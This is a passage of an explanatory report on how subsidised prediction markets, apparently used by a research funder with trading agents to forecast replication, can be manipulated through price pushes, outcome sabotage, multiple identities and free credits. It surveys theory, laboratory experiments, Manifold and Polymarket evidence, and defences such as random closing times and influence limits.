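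In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that a manipulator that buys does raise the price if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. The improvement in accuracy is an average over all the motives the manipulator might have and all the information traders might hold. He adds that the theory makes assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. An average offers some reassurance to a funder with hundreds of questions, but a funder deciding a single large grant could be misled if the other agents guess wrong on that question.

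### When nobody corrects the price

Traders can allow for a push only if they suspect one and know its likely direction. Suppose nobody has heard of the rival laboratory, and its agent sells until the price falls from 90% to 50%. The others might reasonably put an 80% chance on the seller having real evidence for 50%, and so correct the price only to 58%. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models the price after an attack and reaches a similar conclusion. Later trades partly undo the push, more slowly as the price approaches its old level. Some of the effect can last, because traders learn from the false price. The model predicts that markets are harder to manipulate when they have more traders and when those traders have less to learn from the price.

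Honest agents also need money, and in this example they need more than the attacker. Pushing the price from 90% to 50% takes a stake of $58.78 at b = $100, but buying it back up to 90% takes $160.94. If ten honest agents have $10 each, spending all of it after the first push only brings the price back to 82%. The attacker can then push it to 50% again, and it stays there because the honest agents have no money left. The two pushes lose the attacker about $71 on average, for an outside gain of $1,000.

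A larger subsidy makes this problem worse. The deterrence rule requires a b of $2,717, and at that level the same $100 from honest agents would raise the price from 50% to less than 52%. The sponsor then relies entirely on the expected loss to deter the attacker. If an attacker miscalculates and pushes the price anyway, honest agents will barely be able to move it back.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple formula for markets in which traders deal with one another. If one rich trader sticks to a false valuation and the rest are right on average, the error in the settled price equals the rich trader's share of all the money times the error in its valuation. For example, if a trader with 30% of the money insists on 50% when the true probability is 90%, the price would settle at 78%.

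In their simulations, 100 well-informed traders faced one trader that overvalued the contract by 10 cents. That trader needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, though this figure depends on the settings. It made little difference to the market's recovery from an attack if the other traders copied the market price moderately, but when they relied on the price alone, the market recovered more slowly and oscillated. The simulated traders received new evidence about the truth at every step, which makes the market look more robust than one where traders must pay for evidence. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found in the laboratory that well-funded manipulators can destroy a market's ability to combine information.

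### Choosing when to read the price

An attacker that trades last pays to move the price only once, because no one trades afterward to correct it. If the funder reads the price at noon on Friday, the rival's agent can push it one second before noon.

The funder can instead close the market at a random moment. Suppose honest agents take ten minutes to correct a push, and the funder draws the closing time from a ten-hour window. Each push then has a 1 in 60 chance of being in place at the close, so it is worth $16.67 on average to an attacker with $1,000 to gain. With b at $100, the push costs $36.81, so the attack is no longer profitable. The minimum b falls from $2,717 to about $45, and the worst-case loss falls from $1,883 to about $31.

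This works only if honest agents correct the price. Otherwise, a single push lasts for the whole window. To undo all sixty pushes by a determined attacker, the honest agents would together have to tie up about $4,400, even at the lower b. The funder must also keep the closing time secret, including from any of its own staff who might trade.

Averaging the price over the window has a similar effect. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes how GE Energy did this in 2005 and 2006. Employees traded on new technology ideas, and the company funded those with the highest average price over the last five days. With a ten-hour average, a push in the last ten minutes can move the funder's forecast by at most 1.5 percentage points. To bring the whole average down to 50%, an attacker would need sixty pushes, at an expected cost of about $2,200.

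Neither method protects a forecast close to a cutoff. If the funder refuses renewals below 85%, the rival can hold the price just under that level for all ten hours at an expected cost of about $65.

### When an interested agent can still be honest

The funder may not want to exclude everyone with an outside interest, since the study's author probably knows more about the study than anyone else. A reader of Hanson's blog post asked how an insider could prove that it isn't a manipulator. Chen and colleagues answer this for an LMSR in which Alice trades once, then Bob trades once, and everyone knows that Alice gains from a higher closing price.

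In one of their examples, scaled here to b = $100, Alice receives $1 for each percentage point of the closing price. Her private fact justifies a forecast of 64% if it is favourable and 54% if it is unfavourable. Bob's information matters much more, but Alice's fact always shifts the final probability by 10 percentage points. If Bob believes whatever she reports, an Alice with an unfavourable fact can report 64%, lose $2.10 in the market and gain $10 outside it, so plain honesty is not an equilibrium.

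Alice can still convey a favourable fact by exaggerating it. If her fact were unfavourable, reporting 74.7% would lose her the full $10, so pretending it was favourable wouldn't be worthwhile at that level or above. If her fact is favourable, reporting 74.7% instead of 64% costs her only about $2.80. So if Bob treats 74.7% as the sign of a favourable fact, she reports 74.7% when she has one and 54% when she doesn't. Bob can then tell which fact she has and set the right closing price. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers get an expensive education because it costs them less than it would cost others.

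This kind of equilibrium exists exactly when Alice would be willing to push the price at least as high with a favourable fact as with an unfavourable one. That always holds if her information is independent of Bob's. It can fail if the two are related. For instance, if an unfavourable fact for Alice makes it likely that Bob has a favourable one, she has more to gain from deceiving him. There can also be equilibria in which Alice sometimes makes the same report whatever she knows, so some information is lost. Chen and colleagues give reasons to expect the informative equilibria but can't rule out the others.

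Uncertainty about Alice's motive is more damaging. If there is any chance that she has an outside interest large enough to make lying worthwhile, no equilibrium reveals all the information. An honest Alice with a favourable fact reports 64%, and so would an interested Alice who wants to look honest. A funder that admits strangers faces this uncertainty about every agent. Asking operators to declare their interests would help if they told the truth, because other agents can allow for an interest they know about.

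The funder can also restore plain honesty by raising b until pretending costs more than it gains. In the example, this takes a b of about $476, which means a worst-case loss of about $330 if the market opens at 50%. Lying then doesn't pay even if Alice has an outside interest, so Bob no longer has to know whether she has one. But all of this relies on Bob trading after her. If Alice trades last, she has nobody to convince and can simply push the price.

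### Agents that can change the outcome

Some agents can change the outcome as well as the price. A technician at the replicating laboratory could buy "will not replicate" and then spoil the experiment. If the price of "will replicate" is 90%, an agent that is certain the replication will fail can earn up to b ln(10), which is $230 when b is $100 and $6,256 when b is $2,717. This can be more than the sponsor's maximum loss, because the agent also wins the stakes of the honest agents that raised the price to 90%.

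A larger subsidy therefore discourages people from pushing the price but gives anyone who can change the outcome more reason to do so. Suppose spoiling the experiment costs $5,000, counting the risk of being caught. The sponsor has to keep b below about $2,171 to make sabotage unprofitable, but needs b above $2,717 to deter the rival's single push. No value of b does both, so the sponsor would have to rely on a random closing time or keep people with influence over the experiment out of the market.

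Chakraborty and Das (2016), in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, analyse a market in which the traders decide the outcome. Alice and Bob each get one chance to trade, then vote yes or no. The contract pays $1 if both vote yes, 50 cents if they disagree, and nothing if both vote no. There is some chance that Bob won't trade, in which case he votes honestly.

If Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice collude without communicating. In an LMSR that opens at 50%, Alice can lower the price to 20%. She then profits more from a low outcome, which commits her to voting no. Bob does best to lower the price to zero and vote no as well. With b at $100, Alice earns $47.00 and Bob earns $22.31, together the sponsor's entire $69.31. Alice stops at 20% because if she went any lower, Bob would earn more by voting yes and moving the price back to 50%. The closing price predicts the vote perfectly, but the sponsor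 learns nothing from it about what either of them thought.

If Bob probably won't trade, Alice has to predict his honest vote, and her price becomes informative. In the LMSR, this requires at least an 80% chance that he stays out, and usually more. The size of b doesn't affect that threshold. But Chakraborty and Das fix Bob's chance of trading in advance, and a real Bob would have more reason to trade if the subsidy were larger.

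Traders on Polymarket have changed outcomes for profit on a large scale, taking the money from other traders rather than a sponsor. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After the contract launched, net order flow on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The paper classified a window as manipulated if its final burst of order flow, relative to normal trading in that window, was among the largest 10%. When a burst went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in other windows. News could also cause a burst that overturns a favourite, but part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which is more consistent with manipulation.

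In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push now has a sixth of its former effect. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that fall is to be expected, because the researchers selected the accounts for their earlier profits. However, the bursts that remained also stopped deciding outcomes. A funder could likewise settle a replication question on the combined result from several laboratories, so that a saboteur would have to spoil more than one experiment.

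## Experiments in which people tried to manipulate the price

In theory, a manipulator can make a forecast better or worse, depending on whether honest agents notice the manipulation and can afford to undo it. Economists have tested this on people in at least six experiments, and the results look contradictory. Manipulators did no measurable harm in two of the experiments and made the price worthless as a forecast in a third. In the largest experiment, the effects of small, random pushes to the price were still visible two months later.

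Five of the six experiments took place in a laboratory and used a double auction instead of an automated market maker. Traders in a double auction post bids (offers to buy) and asks (offers to sell), and a trade happens when someone accepts one. No sponsor adds money, so one trader's gain is another's loss.

### Manipulators who paid for their own losses

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*, ran eight sessions in which a total of 96 students traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters told half the traders one of the two amounts it would not pay and told the other half the other, so the traders together always had enough information to know the correct amount. In the manipulation treatment, half the traders also received a bonus that rose with the median trading price.

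These manipulators bid higher, but prices did not become significantly less accurate. The other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted the price to go, and their trades offset the higher bids.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because prices reflected little of the traders' information even without manipulators. If the market had combined that information perfectly, an asset worth 100 units more would have traded for 100 units more. It traded for only about 20 more (a slope of 0.20). Manipulators therefore had little information to remove, and a modest further loss could easily go undetected in eight sessions.

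A funder cares less about the price itself than about whether it misleads the people who read it. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) tested this by adding observers who couldn't trade and whose only information came from watching the market. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a private clue that was right two times in three. Observers earned a fixed sum for guessing the value correctly. The manipulators shared a target value, unrelated to the true one, and their bonus rose with the percentage of observers who guessed the target.

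The manipulators tried to move prices, but the researchers found no evidence that this made observers' guesses less accurate. As in the 2006 experiment, prices combined only part of the traders' information, but that was enough to help the observers.

Both designs made manipulation unattractive. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) point out in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that each manipulator gained from a false price no matter who paid to create it, so each had a reason to leave the expensive trades to the others. The observers' yes/no guesses could also hide considerable damage from manipulation. Someone whose confidence falls from 99% to 51% still gives the same answer, but a funder that renews grants above 85% would renew at 99% and not at 51%.

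### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favour the manipulator. They had in mind manipulators such as a terrorist group that knows its own plans and would willingly lose money to hide them. They kept the asset worth either 0 or 100 and the clues that were right two times in three, but this time the observers showed how confident they were by dividing a budget between the two outcomes.

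Eight ordinary traders each started every three-minute period with 300 units of laboratory money. In 16 of the 20 periods, a manipulator joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the money. The manipulator knew the asset's value and earned nothing from trading. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much of their budgets the observers put on the wrong outcome. It was $6.25 for a period in which they put half their budgets there on average, and $12.50 if they put everything there. Four people who had all traded in an earlier session took turns as the manipulator. The others knew that a manipulator might be active but not when.

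The researchers also ran a treatment with no manipulator in which the ordinary traders had 450 units each, to check whether extra money alone would disrupt the market. The price figures below are averages calculated from the results that they list for each period:

| | Ordinary market | Ordinary traders with more money | Market with manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the average price and the value implied by all the clues | 0.69 | 0.59 | about 0 |
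| Average price when the clues together favoured 100 | 73 | 76 | 57 |
| Average price when the clues together favoured 0 | 59 | 62 | 58 |

Prices were too high in all three treatments when the clues favoured a value of 0, but in the first two they were higher still when the clues favoured 100. That difference disappeared in the treatment with manipulators. Observers with earlier experience of the experiment did no better than chance. Inexperienced observers' forecasts had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, so they would have done better to ignore the market.

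The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their starting money. The manipulators' strategies varied. In the last four periods with a manipulator, two manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth, and one kept it flat by accepting other people's offers. An observer therefore couldn't assume that the price was the reverse of the right answer.

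Each treatment had only one session, which is a serious weakness. Deck and colleagues chose this so that all the observers in a treatment would watch the same markets, but as a result each column of the table describes a single group of eight traders. The 20 periods are not independent tests, because a group that happened to trade badly would do so repeatedly. The experiment is good evidence that a rich manipulator *can* ruin a market, but a sponsor can't use it to estimate how often that would happen.

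### How long a push lasts

Manipulating the price does no harm if honest traders undo the change before anyone reads the price. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, studied this using a trading robot that followed a fixed rule and had no outside reward. Their experiment had 432 students, with twelve trading in each of 36 sessions. The asset was worth 125, 375 or 525 units, and each round lasted five minutes.

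In half the sessions, the robot bought ten of the students' 48 shares early in each round, bidding up to 20 units more than the highest existing bid. It then sold those ten shares and four of its own. The students knew that an uninformed robot was trading but didn't know what rule it followed.

Veiga and Vorsatz compared markets with and without the robot for every combination of the three values and three ways of distributing information. The robot had no significant effect on the closing price in any of the nine comparisons. It raised the average price during the round in one of them, where the asset was worth only 125, four traders knew this, and the other eight knew nothing. That average was 303 with the robot and 234 without it, but the closing prices were closer, at 237 and 213. The uninformed traders probably mistook the robot's early purchases for those of an insider.

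One result in nine at the usual level of significance could be due to chance, but an earlier experiment by the same researchers makes this less likely. In *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market* (2009), only three of twelve traders knew the value, and the robot's ten shares were much larger relative to the students' 24. When the asset was worth little, the robot raised even the closing price.

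The robot also made money. In the later experiment, it averaged between 1,391 and 1,502 units a round, depending on how the researchers distributed the information, while a trader who did nothing could expect 1,367. The robot and the manipulators in the experiment by Deck and colleagues are therefore counterexamples to the idea that trading losses will keep attackers away. A manipulator loses money if it ends up holding contracts at a bad price, but it can profit if other traders follow its first trades and then buy its contracts.

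An attacker that needs only a false closing price has an easier task, because other traders need to believe it only briefly. In *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2011) gave manipulators in a laboratory market incentives like those in many real cases of manipulation. The manipulators made prices less accurate and the market less liquid.

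Real forecasting questions can stay open for months, and traders may not check them every day. The largest experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation under those conditions. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money site with the constant-product market maker, to three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought "no" in another until it fell by five points, and left the third alone. They traded once in each manipulated market, between December 2023 and April 2024, and recorded what happened to the price.

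The two groups of pushed markets started ten points apart on average. If other traders had undone every push, the gap would have fallen to zero:

| Time since the push | Gap between the two groups | Share of the push remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. It also includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where the push could hardly affect the final price. In the other 771 markets, about 59% of the push remained.

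In markets where people had traded in the 24 hours before the push, 51% of the push disappeared within a week, compared with 19% in the others. Most markets in the sample had no recent trading, so much of the lasting effect came from markets that few people were watching. When the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, traders could check the price against another forecast, and they undid 47% of the push, compared with 23% when it didn't. Traders undid 33% of the push in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the rest.

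Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also warn that they didn't assign these features at random, so a popular question might be harder to manipulate for some reason other than the number of traders. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), 63% of the push remained after a week.

Low rewards probably explain part of this. The researchers excluded markets where moving the price by five points would have cost more than 200 units of play money, an amount a trader could convert into a $2 donation to charity. Under the constant-product formula, a trader who was certain that the original 50% price was right could expect to make at most about 10 cents by reversing such a move. Real traders would be less certain, so they would expect to make less.

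Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them. They pushed prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups shrank but remained on all six days with complete data. In markets with recent trading, traders undid 43% of the push with real money and 51% with play money, so there is no sign that real money made traders more vigilant.

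The economist Colin Camerer got a different result when he placed large random bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. People bet on horses all the time and may largely agree on what the odds should be, but they have much less to go on for a one-off question about a psychology study.

Closing the market at a random moment, or averaging the price over several hours, protects a funder only if honest agents correct a manipulated price within minutes, but on a Manifold market with little trading they may take weeks.

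### When decision-makers stop trusting the price

Manipulators can also do damage by making people ignore accurate prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied this with 168 people in 14 sessions. Each session had eight traders and four managers and ran for 14 periods. In each period, one of three outcomes was true, and the traders traded a separate contract on each outcome in a double auction. The experimenters ruled out one false outcome for four of the traders and the other false outcome for the remaining four, so the traders together had enough information to identify the true one.

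After two minutes of trading, the managers saw the prices of all the trades and voted for either the status quo or one of three policies, each suited to one outcome. The right policy earned every manager 400 units, a wrong one cost them 400, and the status quo earned them 100. A manager should therefore vote for a policy only if it has more than a 62.5% chance of being right.

In eight of the 14 periods, two traders were manipulators. Each received 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the outcome that these two traders knew to be false. In seven sessions, the experimenters announced at the start of each period whether manipulators were present. In the other seven, they told the participants who weren't manipulators only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

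| | True outcome had the highest price | Votes for the right policy | Average payoff from the managers' votes | Payoff from always following the highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knows it | 93% | 88% | 312 | 343 |
| No manipulators, but people suspect them | 95% | 71% | 237 | 374 |
| Manipulators, and everyone knows it | 75% | 53% | below 100 | about 200 |
| Manipulators, and people only suspect them | 68% | 47% | below 100 | about 143 |

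The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. The prices indicated the truth as often as in the first row, but the managers gave up 37% of what they could have earned by trusting the prices. Votes for the status quo rose from 2% to 13%. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only seven sessions in each condition.

When manipulators were actually present, the managers earned less than the 100 units they would have received by ignoring the market, because they often voted against it. When everyone knew about the manipulators, 30% of votes were for a policy other than the one with the highest price, not counting votes for the status quo. A large price difference was still a good guide. In the 28 manipulated markets where the highest price was at least four times the second highest, the highest price identified the truth 25 times.

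In Choo and colleagues' model, the two manipulators can raise the false outcome's price until it equals the true outcome's price, but no higher. The real prices were roughly consistent with this. Manipulators made it harder to tell which outcome was true, but they usually didn't make the false outcome's price the highest. They still profited because the managers made mistakes. A manipulator ended up with an average of 605 units when everyone knew about the manipulation and 667 when they didn't, compared with the 250 it could have had by doing nothing and letting the managers choose the right policy.

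A funder that warns its staff that some agents might be manipulators could easily repeat the managers' mistake, because the staff may start to overrule forecasts that are mostly right. It would be safer to decide before trading opens how the price will affect the grant, and to show the staff how accurate earlier forecasts were. Choo and colleagues suggest testing whether such a track record restores trust. In their experiment, the managers were most willing to follow the price in the four manipulated sessions where it was always right, so people may be somewhat able to tell good markets from bad ones.

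### Why the results differ

The manipulators' budgets and pay explain much of the difference between the laboratory results. In the two experiments where manipulators did no measurable harm, they bore their own trading losses and could leave the manipulation to one another. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, two of the eight equally funded traders were manipulators, with a large prize for success. The price became less reliable but was still useful. In the experiment where the price lost all its information, a single manipulator had a third of the money and no reason to care about losses.

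Money doesn't fully explain the results, however. In the formula from Smart and colleagues, a manipulator's effect on the settled price is proportional to its share of the money. If the other traders would have settled on 94%, a manipulator with a third of the money that insisted on 0% would pull the price down to about 63%, which is still on the correct side of 50%. But the formula assumes that the other traders are right on average. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, ordinary traders priced the asset badly even without manipulators, so they had less chance of resisting manipulation.

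It also matters whether the other traders know which way the manipulator is pushing. Hanson, Oprea and Porter's manipulators all wanted a high price, so the other traders could treat high bids with suspicion. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, manipulators gained by hiding the truth, whatever it was, so the other traders couldn't tell which way to correct the price unless they already knew the answer.

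Telling traders that manipulators are present seems to help much less than telling them what the manipulators want. When Choo and colleagues announced that manipulators were present, but not which outcome they favoured, the true outcome had the highest price 75% of the time, compared with 68% without the announcement. A funder that asks operators to declare their interests should publish what each one stands to gain, because a general warning adds little and may frighten the funder's staff.

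The remaining factor is how much the other traders know independently of the price. The robot fooled people when a few insiders knew everything and the rest knew nothing, but it had no significant effect when all twelve traders had partial information. A second forecast, on Metaculus, seems to have similarly given Manifold traders a reason to disagree with the price.

Rasooly and Rozzi simulated this with a constant-product market maker. Traders who took their beliefs entirely from the current price never undid a five-point push. A market of 11 traders with fixed, widely spread beliefs undid only about 40% of it, because the manipulator kept its shares and the others were too cautious to take the whole opposite position. Traders who agreed more closely before the push undid more of it.

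An attack on the replication market would probably resemble the Manifold experiment more than the laboratory ones. The rival wouldn't announce itself, few agents would have independent evidence, and a five-point push in the price would look like an ordinary trade. Subsidies are also worst at deterring this kind of attack, because a small push costs the attacker little.

### What the experiments can't show about a subsidised market

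Only the Manifold experiment, of the six, used an automated market maker, and it was not an LMSR. Jian and Sami ran market scoring rules in the laboratory, but they studied bluffing for profit inside the market. None of the six experiments varied the subsidy to find how much stops an attack, so the rule for choosing a b large enough to deter a manipulator remains theoretical.

In a double auction, a manipulator can trade only if somebody accepts its offer or has posted one it can accept, so the cost of moving the price depends on what other traders are offering. In an LMSR, b and the current price determine that cost in advance. An attacker can't reduce it by finding a careless trader to sell to, but it can recover the money later if other agents copy its trades.

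Honest traders in the laboratory also had different incentives from those in a subsidized market, because they could earn money only from each other or from the manipulator. A subsidy should attract more information before an attack begins, and a better-informed market is harder to manipulate. But a high b makes it expensive for agents with small budgets to push the price back, and these experiments didn't test that effect separately.

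Prices in several of the laboratory markets were also biased upward, which might not happen in an LMSR. Veiga and Vorsatz didn't let students sell shares they didn't own, so people who thought the price was too high could do little once they had sold all their shares. An asset worth 125 closed at an average of 213 even when four traders knew its value and there was no robot. In an LMSR, anyone with money who thinks the price is too high can buy "will not replicate". This may not remove the bias entirely, because Deck and colleagues let traders create new shares to sell and prices were still too high.

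Double auctions do have one advantage, which is that the person reading the forecast can learn from the bids and asks as well as the price. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, the manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and asks. The balance between bids and asks therefore continued to predict the asset's value after the price had stopped doing so, and the most successful observers used it. Tila and Porter similarly found, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, that forecasters did better when they could watch every bid, ask and trade than when they saw only a summary of prices. A plain LMSR has no waiting bids or asks, so a funder that uses one loses this information.

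The funder would still see the sequence of trades. In the same experiment, periods with an active manipulator averaged about 26 trades, compared with 16 in periods without one, and average prices were closer to 50. Heavy trading that leaves the price near the middle might be a warning sign. But it could also mean that two honest agents disagree, and an attacker that knew the funder was watching for this pattern could trade less.

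People in a two-hour laboratory session may also be a poor guide to how software behaves when it can watch a market all day. Constant monitoring should help manipulated prices recover faster if the agents have the money and information to correct them. But when Rasooly and Rozzi manipulated prices on Manifold, automated programs already made a large portion of the trades there, and many of the price changes still lasted for weeks.

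## When one operator runs many identities

A manipulator with one account has to spend its own money each time it pushes the price. In an LMSR, opening more accounts doesn't reduce that cost unless the sponsor gives each account something for free.

### Why splitting a trade gains nothing

Suppose an operator divides a purchase among m accounts. Write S_0 for the market maker's holdings before the first account trades, S_1 for the holdings after it trades, and so on up to S_m. The accounts together pay

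[C(S_1) − C(S_0)] + [C(S_2) − C(S_1)] + … + [C(S_m) − C(S_(m−1))] = C(S_m) − C(S_0),

which is what a single account would have paid for the whole purchase. The contracts also pay the same amount whichever account holds them, so the operator's profit is the same in every outcome.

For example, with b at $100 and a price of 50%, one account can buy 219.72 "will replicate" contracts for $160.94 and raise the price to 90%. If two accounts buy 109.86 contracts each, the first pays $69.31 and raises the price to 75%. The second pays $91.63 because it starts from the higher price, so the total is still $160.94.

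Trades by other agents in between make no difference. The cost formula doesn't depend on who is trading, so one account with the same money could have made the same trades at the same times and prices.

Splitting can even tie up more money. Suppose the operator changes its mind after buying the 219.72 contracts. A single account can sell them back for $160.94. If a second account instead buys 219.72 "will not replicate" contracts, it pays another $58.78. The two accounts have then paid $219.72 for positions that together pay exactly $219.72, but only when the market resolves.

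The proof covers only payments inside the market and assumes that other agents would respond the same way to one account as to many.

### Free credits and other gifts

Suppose the funder wants to attract newcomers and gives every new account 10 free credits, each worth a dollar in the market. An operator opens 17 accounts and has all of them buy "will replicate". The first 16 spend 160 credits and raise the price from 50% to 89.9%, and the last one needs less than one credit to reach 90%. The purchases cost $160.94 in total, and the free credits cover all of it.

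If the funder lets agents exchange their credits for money, it also pays for the attack. When the study replicates, the 17 accounts hold $228.78 in winnings and unspent credits, and the funder has received nothing from them. The market maker's $69.31 cap no longer limits the funder's loss, because every credit the funder gives away adds to it.

If the funder lets agents keep only what they win above their original 10 credits, an operator can exploit that rule with two accounts. One spends its 10 credits on 19.09 "will replicate" contracts, and the other spends its 10 on 20.90 "will not replicate" contracts. The operator keeps $9.09 if the study replicates and $10.90 if it doesn't, without knowing anything about the study. The price ends at 49.5%, so the trades look like an ordinary disagreement.

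Paying agents for taking part has a similar effect. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which a sponsor divides a reward of 10 equally among all identities, and each identity costs 0.1 to create. An operator facing three other identities nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. By the same formula, it nets the most, about 6.8, with 14.

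The other participants can do the same calculation. If four operators all choose their number of identities strategically, each creates 18 or 19 in the equilibrium that Mazorra Roig and Della Penna describe. Together they spend about 7.5 of the sponsor's 10 on creating fake identities and share the rest.

An operator can also use extra accounts to get around several other rules. If the funder limits each account to a stake of $20 so that no rich trader can dominate, an operator can still make the $160.94 push with nine accounts. Extra accounts also defeat the one-turn rule against bluffing and WALLA's tax on large stakes.

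Extra accounts can also mislead other traders. Suppose four accounts buy, and the other agents assume that each paid $1 for its own verdict on the original data. Four independent verdicts that agree would justify a price of 94%. But if one operator bought a single verdict and traded on it through all four accounts, the right price is 67%. Honest agents that run the same model can unintentionally cause a similar mistake.

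### A case on Polymarket

The best-documented recent case of an operator apparently running many identities comes from Polymarket, and the reward involved didn't yet exist. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025. Wash trading is buying and selling between accounts that belong to one person, or to people working together, to inflate trading volume without taking a real position.

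A simple search for two accounts passing the same contract back and forth misses most complicated schemes. The researchers instead gave each wallet (an account on the blockchain) a starting score based on how consistently it closed its positions. They then repeatedly adjusted each wallet's score towards the scores of the wallets it traded with. An honest market maker also opens and closes many positions, but it trades with all sorts of wallets, so its score falls. Wallets that open and close positions mainly with each other keep high scores.

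The method flagged about 176,000 wallets, or 14% of the 1.26 million that had ever traded, and nearly 25% of all trading volume. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and was back at about 20% in early October. The method flagged 45% of all volume in sports markets but only 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

These are estimates, because nobody can prove from trades alone that two wallets have the same owner. But shared display names and direct transfers of money between wallets also pointed to groups of wallets, some with tens of thousands of members, that traded almost entirely among themselves.

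The likely motive was a new cryptocurrency token that traders expected Polymarket to hand out according to past activity. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it would. It didn't check users' identities or charge trading fees at the time, so extra wallets and extra volume cost almost nothing. Sirolly told Fortune (2025) that genuine trading peaks after news about the events, whereas wash trading is more likely to peak after rumours about the token. The groups typically lost money on the trades themselves because outsiders sometimes intercepted their orders, so they must have expected a reward from somewhere else.

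Polymarket uses an order book, but wash trading is just as easy in an LMSR. An account can repeatedly buy 219.72 contracts for $160.94 and, if nobody trades in between, sell them back for the same amount. Path independence, which makes splitting a trade pointless, also makes these round trips free. A 1% fee would make each round trip cost $3.22, but it would also discourage honest agents from making small corrections. A better solution is for the funder never to reward volume or treat it as a sign that many people agree with the forecast.

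### Letting newcomers earn their influence

A sponsor that wants agents with no money to take part has to let them affect the forecast without a deposit, but it can still limit how much harm each new identity does. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes a way to do this for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. The method is to score each participant by how much it improves the existing forecast, an idea borrowed from prediction markets.

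The sponsor chooses n, the largest number of fake identities it wants to withstand, and c, the most damage it is willing to accept from all of them together. For yes/no forecasts, measuring error as (forecast − outcome)², the method can work as follows:

1. Each new identity starts with a balance of c/n.
2. When an identity submits a forecast, the system moves the published forecast only part of the way towards it. A balance of 0.1 moves it a tenth of the way, and a balance of 1 or more moves it the whole way.
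3. After resolution, the system subtracts the error of the identity's own forecast from the error of the forecast it found. It multiplies the result by the fraction from step 2 and adds it to the balance. The balance therefore rises if the identity's forecast was better and falls if it was worse.

An identity's balance can't fall below zero, because the error is never more than 1 and the fraction is never more than the balance. Squared error is convex, so moving a forecast part of the way towards a bad report does no more damage than the identity loses from its balance. The n identities start with a total balance of c, so together they can do at most c in net damage.

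An identity also gains the most balance, on average, by reporting what it believes, because step 3 scores its full report, not the weakened version the system publishes.

Suppose n is 10 and c is 1, so each newcomer starts with 0.1. A c of 1 is the damage from turning one perfect forecast into a completely wrong one. Five questions all open at 50%, and the answer to each turns out to be "yes". The table compares an honest agent that always reports 90% with a saboteur that always reports 10%, each working alone.

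| Question | Honest agent's balance before | Published forecast | Saboteur's balance before | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 54.0% | 0.100 | 46.0% |
| 2 | 0.124 | 55.0% | 0.044 | 48.2% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 56.2% | 0.019 | 49.2% |
| 4 | 0.191 | 57.6% | 0.009 | 49.7% |
| 5 | 0.236 | 59.5% | 0.004 | 49.9% |

The saboteur adds 0.072 to the total error over the five questions and can hardly add any more. Ten saboteurs together could never add more than 1, no matter how many questions they answered.

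If nobody else trades, an operator can't build up a balance by having one identity spoil a forecast and another repair it, because the second identity gains no more than the first loses.

### What honest newcomers lose

The limit also restricts the honest agent. If the funder had published the agent's 90% forecasts directly, the total error over the five questions would have been 0.05. With the limit it is 0.95, and with no agent it would have been 1.25. The limit therefore removes about three quarters of the improvement the agent could have made.

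How long this lasts depends on n. Suppose the honest agent's 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten, and the existing forecast is always 50%. Each success multiplies the agent's balance by 1.24, and each failure by 0.44. If the funder wants protection from 10 identities, the agent starts at 0.1 and typically needs about 21 questions to reach full influence. For 1,000 identities, it starts at 0.001 and needs about 62 questions. For a million, it needs about 124.

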